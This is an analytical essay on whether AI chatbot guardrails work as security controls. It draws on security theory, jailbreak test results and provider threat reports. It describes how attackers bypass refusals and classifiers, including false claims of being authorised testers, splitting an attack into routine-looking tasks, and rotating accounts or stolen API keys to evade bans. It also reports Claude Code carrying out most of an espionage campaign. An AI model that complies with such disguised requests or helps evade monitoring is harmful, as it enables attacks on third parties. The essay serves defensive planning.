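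Guardrails resemble the defence-in-depth features, since providers concede that they can't stop every jailbreak. The reasoning about risk fits guardrails less well, because User Account Control has a real boundary behind it, but often nothing else in the product is behind a chatbot's guardrails. Anyone who gets past them all has the harmful answer. Any remaining obstacles are outside the product, such as the difficulty of laboratory work or the defences of the network under attack.

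The reference monitor is an older and more demanding version of the strict idea. James Anderson described it in 1972 in work for the US Air Force, which was worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts on its shared computers. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. NIST includes the reference monitor as one control among many and requires the same three properties.

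A provider can meet the requirement that a classifier always be invoked by running it on every exchange. Users can't alter software on the provider's servers, though they choose the text it reads. But nobody can test a classifier completely. A reference monitor looks up a permission, whereas a classifier estimates whether ordinary language is harmful. There are endless possible passages to test, and the classifier is a trained model that no one can check line by line. Neither classifiers nor refusal training can be a security boundary in the strict sense.

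Account checks come closer to being a security control, because software can look up whether a customer is on the approved list for a model such as Claude Mythos 5. A provider can therefore restrict who uses a model, even though it can't build a security boundary into the model itself.

### Work factor

Between "reduces risk" and "nobody can cross it" lies a more useful question, which is how much it costs to get past a safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper whose design principles engineers still cite, call this cost the work factor. A planner compares it with the attacker's resources:

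W > R

A mechanism is adequate against an attacker if getting past it takes more resources than that attacker has, though it may not be adequate against an attacker with more.

Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing a guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second. The password is therefore a reasonable safeguard against guessing by hand but offers almost no protection against a computer.

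Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the work factor principle would suit computers well. Attackers rarely defeat a sound mechanism by trying every possibility. They look for an implementation mistake or wait for a hardware failure, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, by the early 1970s "tiger teams" had systematically found flaws that let them into computer systems, but there was not yet enough experience to apply work factor estimates effectively.

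Finding a jailbreak is more like looking for a mistake than guessing a password, so the doubt applies to guardrails too. Providers have an advantage over the engineers of 1975 because they can pay many people to attack a model and record how long each one takes. But jailbreaks are easy to share. If one takes 40 hours to find and 200 people use it before the provider closes it, the search time averages 12 minutes per person.

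### Four familiar safeguards

Everyday safeguards are easier to judge than guardrails because people have long experience of their failures.

| Safeguard | Common way past it | Reduces risk? | A boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password check | Guess or steal the password | Yes | It can guard one, but can't tell a thief from the owner |
| Door lock | Pick it, or break a window | Yes | No |
| Spam filter | Reword the message | Yes | No |
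| Antivirus software | Use new or self-altering code | Yes | No |

A password check can come close to a reference monitor, because engineers can make it small, put it in front of every login and test it thoroughly. It still admits a thief who has the right password, but then the password's secrecy has failed and the software has no flaw to fix. A password's strength depends on its work factor, the effort needed to guess it. One user in the Talos logs tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website, enough to test every four-letter password four times, without finding one that worked.

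A door lock usually protects only one of several ways into a building, and burglars can pick it. Most people still lock their doors, and Saltzer and Schroeder count locking the computer room as a security technique.

Safety classifiers most resemble spam filters and antivirus software, which also judge content and get some of it wrong. NIST lists both as controls. Its entry on spam covers filters that learn from users' corrections, and its entry on malicious code includes artificial intelligence techniques that look for suspicious characteristics or behaviour. Organisations must plan for false positives from antivirus software, and NIST tells them to rely on other controls, such as secure coding and monitoring, where antivirus software can't detect malicious code. Security teams thus depend on safeguards that they know will miss some attacks, so guardrails can't be ruled out as security controls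 just because people can bypass them.

Email filters work under easier conditions than AI guardrails. An organisation receives enough spam to measure how often its filter fails, and one missed advertisement does almost no harm. Requests for help with a biological weapon are too rare to measure failures this way, and missing one could do serious harm.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that guardrails fail as security controls combines four premises:

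1. A determined attacker can get past any guardrail.
2. A safeguard that a determined attacker can get past is not a security control.
3. Nobody can predict how much effort it will take to get past a guardrail, so planners can't rely on the delay either.
4. A security control protects an organisation's own systems, whereas guardrails protect outsiders from the provider's product.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the conclusion. Premise 3 is a response to people who would accept a safeguard that only slows attackers down. Premise 4 would be an objection to guardrails even if they never failed.

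**Can attackers get past any guardrail?** In *Jailbreak-Proof AI Security*, Xage, which sells competing products, calls guardrails "fundamentally fragile" because they work on natural language, which is flexible and ambiguous. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy that sells AI security assessments, cites a mathematical proof that static guardrails have fundamental limits against an infinite range of hostile prompts. It attributes the proof to a senior scientist at the US standards institute. Anthropic also acknowledges that probably no model is fully jailbreak-proof.

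The premise is probably true, but proving that a successful attack exists doesn't show how long it will take to find. A twelve-letter password can also be guessed, but a computer trying a million guesses a second would need about 3,000 years to try every possibility. The word "static" also matters, because providers retrain their classifiers when they learn of a bypass. Pivot Point Security itself advises firms to test and strengthen guardrails so that jailbreaks take more effort.

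**Must a control stop determined attackers?** The familiar safeguards are strong evidence that it need not, and so is Windows. Microsoft, which defines the strict standard, issues security fixes every month, including some for broken boundaries. A boundary differs from a weaker safeguard mainly in what its maker promises to do when it fails.

The best support for the premise is Saltzer and Schroeder's passage on computers that had features to prevent mistakes but no real protection. Such features could make it likely that any breach was deliberate, but the paper calls it a mistake to claim that they "provide any security". A critic could likewise say that guardrails stop only people who aren't trying. The comparison is not exact, because someone who asks a chatbot for ransomware and gives up after a refusal did not make a mistake, and turning that person away may prevent a crime. But a planner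 worried about deliberate intruders should take the warning seriously, because they keep trying.

**Is the effort unpredictable?** This premise is the strongest of the four, because engineers have had the same doubt about work factor since 1975. Testing partly answers it, since a provider that has watched many skilled people attack a model can roughly estimate how long the next attack will take. The estimate covers only the people and methods in the test, however, and it may no longer hold when the provider changes the model or the threshold. The next section reports the results of such tests.

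The uncertainty matters more when a single failure would do more harm. The premise rules out relying on a guardrail alone against rare, extreme harms, but it is a much weaker reason not to rely on one alone against common, smaller harms.

NIST's definition of a security control concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, the provider's system keeps working normally and the ransomware damages other people's systems. On this reading, a guardrail against misuse is a product safety feature, like a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle.

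There are several replies. The same catalogue states that its controls protect individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as the organisation that applies them. It counts an organisation's image and reputation among the things at risk. Its glossary includes violations of acceptable use policies in its definition of a security incident, and most harmful requests to a chatbot violate such policies. Saltzer and Schroeder define unauthorised release as release against the wishes of whoever controls the information, and note that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A customer who jailbreaks a model fits that description well.

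These replies succeed for the provider, which can reasonably treat guardrails as controls on the use of its own system. A hospital that an AI-assisted criminal might attack still can't count the guardrail as one of its own controls, because the hospital has no say over it. A deployer is in between. The catalogue allows an organisation to inherit controls that somebody else runs, but it also notes that customers of mass-market services see little of how the provider manages controls and usually can't demand specific ones. Even if a deployer could inherit a misuse guardrail, it wouldn't protect the deployer against prompt injection, which is a different threat.

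### Five tests for a guardrail

What remains is a question of degree, which a planner can examine guardrail by guardrail. Five tests cover most of what matters.

**Does it cover every route?** Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access for authority. Attackers pick the cheapest way in, so the work factor of a whole system is that of its weakest route:

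W = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Each w is the effort needed to get an equally useful harmful answer by one route. If a model takes 100 hours to jailbreak in the provider's own app but one hour through a partner's website where nobody has switched on the classifier, the system's work factor is one hour for anyone who knows about the website. X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 had a similar gap, because they didn't cover Grok's own app and website.

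**Is its failure rate known under deliberate attack?** A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is little comfort, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If the provider closes the account after 50 attempts, the chance is only about 5%, but an attacker who can open 20 accounts has a 63% chance again. The protection the classifier gives therefore depends a good deal on how well the provider keeps banned users out.

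Attackers learn from refusals, so their attempts aren't independent, and a provider has to measure the rate by letting skilled people attack. NIST's advice on anonymised data offers a model, the "motivated intruder" test, in which people try to identify individuals in the data. The test specifies how much inside knowledge, money, computing power and skill they have. If a jailbreak test reports the same details, a planner can judge which attackers it represents. NIST cautions that a motivated intruder test can't by itself prove that the protection is sufficient.

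**Do its layers fail independently?** The relevant figure is how often one layer misses the attacks that have already beaten another:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If guardrail layers A and B each miss 10% of attacks, and B misses 60% of those that get past A, the two together miss 6%. The provider can't calculate this combined rate from the separate miss rates, so it has to run B on the attacks that get past A.

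A planner can also ask whether one trick would defeat both layers. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys held by different people, so that no single deception is enough. In the Talos logs, a false claim of permission was often enough to get the model to comply. If the same claim also gets past a classifier, the classifier adds little protection against that lie. Checking the customer's identity and authority might expose it.

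**Are its failures visible?** People often complain when a guardrail wrongly blocks them, but a user whose harmful request gets through has what they wanted and doesn't report it. Saltzer and Schroeder make the same observation about access rules, and prefer systems that refuse by default because their mistakes are noticed quickly. A provider that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will hear mostly about false positives, and may make the classifier too permissive unless it also checks its logs for false negatives.

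Logs can serve as what Saltzer and Schroeder called compromise recording in 1975. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but will damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. They thought the idea rarely suited computers, because a clever attacker could erase the traces. A provider keeps its logs on servers that an ordinary user can't reach, which removes much of that problem. It is harder to recognise a successful jailbreak among millions of ordinary conversations.

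After a guardrail fails, providers can respond faster than makers of conventional software, since they can update a classifier on their own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. Whether a quick response limits the damage depends on what the attacker was after. An intruder who needs a model's help at every step of a long attack loses that help when the provider closes the account, at least until they open another, but someone who wanted a single set of instructions already has them. Saltzer and Schroeder note that an army can replace a battle plan once it knows the enemy has seen it. A provider has no equivalent remedy, because the instructions work for anyone who has them.

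## How long do guardrails hold against a determined attacker?

To apply work factor to a guardrail, a planner needs to know how much effort it takes to get past it. Testers publish two kinds of measurement. Some send a model many disguised harmful requests and report the share that get a harmful answer, called the attack success rate. Others record how many hours of expert work, or how much money, it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it keeps working over the many exchanges a harmful project would need. He leads the red team, which attacks systems to test them, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

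Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines a successful attack differently. One may count a profane reply, while another counts only detailed instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. The industry is only starting to agree on a scale. The Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of a method for rating how severe a jailbreak is, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

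AISI's newest published result shows what an attacker could gain by getting past a model's guardrails, but not how long that would take, because AISI had disabled the safeguards for the test. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulation of a company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An attacker would therefore gain more by jailbreaking the newer models than the older one.

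### Tests from the second half of 2026

The most recent test of resistance, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), covers the Claude models Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, the last of which came out in September. An attacking model worked through a list of 7,826 harmful aims without a human expert, changing its approach whenever the target refused. A panel then confirmed which answers were harmful. Attacks run in the same form against all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

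The researchers used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so its apparent step backwards may only reflect a better attacker. The successful attacks covered every category of harm on the list, whereas Fable 5's classifiers cover only a few subjects, so refusal training was probably the only guardrail against many of the requests. The 2.72% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers protect the subjects that Anthropic worries about most.

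FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, searched for universal jailbreaks in June and July (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Its team assembled 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals state a harmful purpose openly. Outside experts reviewed the other half, which are technical requests with little legitimate use in the form requested. The team built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known methods. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations of methods, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

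Three automated judges scored every answer. An answer succeeded only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
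|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About three in four of the expert's candidates worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None worked on two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These counts are probably too low, because when the team checked its judges against human labels on 600 answers, the judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

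A more important limitation of the two rows of zeros is that Timm and colleagues fixed every candidate attack in advance and left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's replies. They describe adaptive attacks as particularly effective against the best-defended models, but much more expensive. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large collection of ready-made attacks, but the test doesn't show whether they would resist a person who studies them.

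### One prompt or several

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests by Cisco, which sells AI security, of 15 closed models, meaning models whose parameters the provider keeps private. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks across all the models in conversations where the attacker could adjust to earlier answers. Cisco's evaluation pipeline marked an attack as successful if the attacker achieved the objective, and Conley and Chang did not recheck those labels.

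| Model | Success rate with one prompt | Success rate over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Attacks succeeded almost equally often against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, but more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 over several turns. The two Grok rows show the same model with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning roughly halved the success rate over several turns, so a business that picks the faster, non-reasoning setting may get a much weaker guardrail without realising it.

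The Nova models resist attacks better over several turns than in one. This is unexpected, because an attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after one. The two sets of attacks probably differ in difficulty, which would explain the result. If so, some of the increase for the other models may also come from the choice of attacks.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters or standing instructions that a finished product might add. Their prompts cover profanity and hate speech as well as violence, and Cisco deliberately chose difficult ones. The 11% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't show how often criminals would succeed. The results are better evidence that single-prompt tests can't replace tests that let the attacker respond to the model.

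### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long skilled attackers take to break a model's safeguards. By May 2026 it had tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released with what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* calls its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, these included multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

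The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives earlier figures for how long guardrails hold, mostly against requests about biological misuse. Its clearest comparison is between two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which let 98% of the harmful requests through. For the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests. The institute calls this a fortyfold increase in effort.

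The other times in the report vary widely:

- On one model, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for requests of another kind.
- On two recent models from different providers, the same kind of biological jailbreak took 30 minutes for one and many times longer for the other.
- An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

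Specialists achieved these times, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop something like the seven-hour attack. Still, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. The answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Hours of human work may not remain the right measure of how long guardrails hold. The UK AI Security Institute's web page for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists a February 2026 announcement of an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If machines can search for jailbreaks, an attacker's computing budget may matter more than skill, and times measured with human experts will overstate the protection.

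### Why fixed prompts overstate protection

A fixed test sends the same prewritten prompts to every model, while in an adaptive test the attacker uses each reply to plan the next attempt. Fixed tests are popular because they are cheap, repeatable and fair between models, but they leave out most of what a determined attacker does.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed candidate jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak in any area, including cyber. AISI's experts had already found one for cyber in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a reader who saw only the leaderboard would not have known about the weakness AISI found.

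*aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, scores models out of 100 on how well they resist jailbreaks. It includes a fixed test and an attack that adapts to the model's replies.

| Model | Score against fixed jailbreaks | Score against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 0 |
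| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 score within one point of each other on the fixed test but differ by up to 58 points on the adaptive one. A buyer who relied on the fixed scores would have no reason to prefer any of the three. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an earlier paper from October 2025, also found that adaptive attackers can defeat most published defences, including many that had looked strong in their original tests.

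One reason for the gap is that providers can prepare for known tests. They train their models and filters on widely shared jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to fail because providers patch them. A model can become very good at recognising old attacks while remaining weak against new ones.

The best evidence on this comes from tests of stand-alone safety classifiers, which a company can download and place in front of any model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them, from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,445 prompts. A classifier scored a point for refusing a harmful prompt or allowing a harmless one. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, got 85.3% right overall, but it got 91.0% right on prompts from public collections and only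 33.8% on 145 new prompts written for the study. The others also did worse on the new prompts. One of IBM's classifiers fell by only 6.5 points, but it started much lower and still got half of the new prompts wrong.

Young can't tell whether the classifiers had seen the public prompts during training or whether his own prompts were harder. He acknowledges that, in writing his own, he may have favoured attacks he expected to work. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, far too small to explain the 57-point fall. He also found that two of the classifiers sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. He did not test the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run around their own models, because the companies' terms of service restrict such attacks. His results are a warning about add-on filters but only weak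 evidence about the classifiers the providers run themselves.

Fixed tests also make a guardrail look stronger than it is because they report an average across attacks. Suppose a test contains 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 999 always fail and one always works. The measured success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can succeed every time. The average is a reasonable guide to harms that add up over many users, such as rude remarks or bad advice. For weapons, one person needs only one reliable method, so the best attack matters far more than the typical one.

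Fixed tests can also understate protection. Cisco's test left out any filters a finished product would have, and no list of prompts reflects what a provider learns by monitoring its own traffic. The understatement is smaller for a provider that relies mainly on refusal training, because it has few other defences for the test to miss.

### The arithmetic of persistence

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get past a guardrail. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 tries and 95% in 300. At one try every two minutes, 100 tries take less than three and a half hours. A guardrail that blocks 99% of attempts will therefore usually stop someone who tries once or twice, but probably not someone who keeps trying for a few hours. At Fable 5's 2.72%, the chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after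 25 tries.

Real tries aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. The 1% is an average over many requests, and some may be much easier than others. Suppose that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. An attacker who wants one of those 99 can try 10,000 times without success. The red-team study of Claude models found a similar pattern. Attacks that succeeded usually did so within the first one or two adjustments, and further adjustments added little. An automated attacker of that kind would have much less than an even chance of success after 25 tries at the same request.

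Skilled people, however, improve with practice. Suppose an attacker has only a 0.1% chance on the first try but learns enough from each refusal to raise it by 0.1 percentage points. After 40 tries, the chance of having succeeded is about 56%, compared with 4% if the attacker learned nothing. Learning probably explains why AISI's experts have always succeeded in the end, even when the first hours produced nothing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team combined the two approaches. They used a program to send thousands of attempts to a model, which eventually gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture.

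An attacker's chance of success also jumps once they find a universal jailbreak. After AISI found its two, they worked on 98% and 89% of harmful requests. A low success rate per try applies only to the search, which anyone who is given the jailbreak can skip. Providers can shorten the time a jailbreak works by fixing the weakness, or interrupt the search by closing accounts.

The same arithmetic limits what a score of zero can prove. If three in every 1,000 random combinations of FAR.AI's methods were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, a search of 1,000 would still have found none about one time in 20. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 that work. The true number may well be zero, but finding out would take a much larger or cleverer search.

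### Is resistance improving?

Some models have clearly become harder to jailbreak. Against the adaptive attack in *aiXamine*, the score rose from 41 to 96 between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, and from 5 to 75 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Even Grok, which remains weak, went from 0 to 38 in two steps. These gains are more convincing than any rise on a fixed test, because the attack adjusts to each model. The time AISI's expert attackers needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours, and experts are a harder test still. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is also respectable, since so many cyber requests have honest uses, but AISI hasn't published an earlier cyber time to compare it with.

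More capable models aren't automatically more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

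Resistance varies with each company's priorities, as expected if it depends on investment. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between the models FAR.AI tested, and the true range may be wider because the figures for the two strongest are statistical lower bounds. A company's newer model can be better in one area and worse in others. FAR.AI's 500 candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in each of the other four areas. Biology is usually the best protected area, partly because providers have worked on it hardest and partly because the most dangerous requests have few innocent uses. Even there, AISI found that coverage can be patchy, with models answering some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

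High scores are least informative for open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove these models' refusals. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 against the adaptive attack in *aiXamine*, higher than any closed model in the comparison, but the test doesn't cover users removing its refusals.

None of these tests has shown a model withstanding skilled attackers who adapt and have unlimited time. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come closest, but the attacks they resisted in FAR.AI's test were fixed, and Fable 5 gave way to a small share of the automated adaptive attacks. It is still unclear whether an expert would need ten hours or a thousand to succeed, which matters a great deal to a provider that hopes to detect an attack before it works.

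Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and on the subject, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anybody do harm. Jailbreaks used to make a model's answers worse, which gave some protection, but they cite recent research suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. Even a correct answer may be of little use to someone who can't carry it out, as the novices in the laboratory trial often couldn't.

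The published times also don't show how an ordinary determined person would do. AISI's attackers do this for a living, and FAR.AI's expert had a library of methods and automated judges. A fraudster or an angry teenager has neither that experience nor those tools, and might give up long before the sixth hour. But they could also find a working jailbreak that someone else had posted on a forum, and not need the six hours.

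## Does raising the attacker's cost help when other models are available?

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to December 2025, so the case for guardrails as security controls depends on delaying attackers long enough to detect them. Finding a bypass takes time, and the attacker spends much of that time on requests that fail. Each failure can alert the provider, which may close the account before an attacker who needs six hours finds a bypass.

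### What an account ban does to the odds

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try will probably succeed within 100 tries. If the provider closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker can get more tries by opening more accounts. Seven accounts raise the chance to about 50%, and 30 raise it to 95%.

The protection therefore depends on how much time and money a new account takes. The attacker in this example needs ten or eleven accounts on average. If each takes ten minutes and a new email address, the bans add less than two hours. If the provider instead checks identities and a false one costs $5,000, an attacker with $30,000 can open six accounts, for a 45% chance of success. At $200 per identity, the same money pays for 150 accounts and makes success almost certain.

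Some people already run many accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-language operator who used several ChatGPT accounts while developing malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. At ten tries each, 29 accounts would give an attacker a 95% chance of success in the example above. Another group that Anthropic investigated used bots that passed automated identity checks to open accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Attackers could use the same tools against AI providers' identity checks.

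The provider also has to decide how many blocked requests justify a ban. A biologist or penetration tester doing legitimate work may trigger ten blocks in an afternoon, which is a reason to be lenient. But if the provider allows 50 tries instead of ten, the attacker's chance of success with a single account rises from about 10% to about 40%.

### What monitoring has caught, and how late

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences,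 and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Refusal training failed against that story. Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, but by then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. Claude sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work, and the operators had to check everything it claimed. Those errors, rather than detection, may explain why most of the targets escaped.

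GTG-1002 was also hard to recognise by the usual signs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It was dangerous because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this pattern. It has also begun blocking prohibited cyber requests in real time on its most capable models, so that it doesn't have to recognise a whole campaign first.

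The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They selected accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how much the effect of a ban can vary.

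| Operation | How far it got | Effect of Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology company | Too late for the data already stolen |
| About 70 fake news sites aimed at six continents | Published at least 8,913 articles, mostly with little real engagement | Removed the account before the sites built an audience |
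| Guided rocket programme in northern Yemen | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Ended the team's access, but it already had simulation tools that work without Claude |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Built and deployed | Ended Claude's engineering help, but the platform runs on local models |
| Platform giving virus researchers covert access to Claude | Classifier blocked the most worrying requests | Operator regained access within days |

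Bans worked best against operations that needed Claude's help for months before they could do much harm, but they were too slow to stop many break-ins. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Others stole customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a paying account, and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

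Bans are also less effective against attackers who use stolen keys. The thief doesn't have to create an identity or pay for usage, and the provider's records attribute the activity to a legitimate customer. The hacktivist rotated between keys so that his traffic blended in with that of their owners. The provider can revoke a stolen key, but it first has to notice the misuse of an account it has good reason to trust.

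The case of the virus researchers better supports the idea that failed attempts attract attention. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a disabling virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It does not claim that any of them intended harm. A refusal alone would have stopped one request, but the investigation exposed the platform and led Anthropic to warn other AI companies and governments.

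Providers can make a ban more useful by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to an account that produced political propaganda in Kenya. Without such a tip, a user banned by one company can start again at another that doesn't know about the ban.

The September report found no misuse of Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of distillation. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 launched only in June, so most of the period had passed before the public could use it. Attackers may also have found older models good enough, or misused the newer ones without being noticed. Providers choose which of the cases they catch to publish, so threat reports can show that monitoring sometimes works but not what share of misuse it catches.

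OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that they were using AI to speed up established methods, without gaining new offensive abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A provider may therefore see only part of an operation and be unable to stop the rest.

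### A safety case built on delay

A provider could use evidence about delay in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from control cases, in which the developer accepts that it can and argues that safeguards make misuse unlikely. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, worked out a control case for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

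The developer sets a threshold, T, for the expected harm its assistant may add through one route to a large-scale disaster. It worries about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a plan as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work. The developer doesn't ban testers during the main test, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Instead, testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score. The amount added depends on how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which a separate team measures.

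The developer uses these times to adjust the novice's chance of success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

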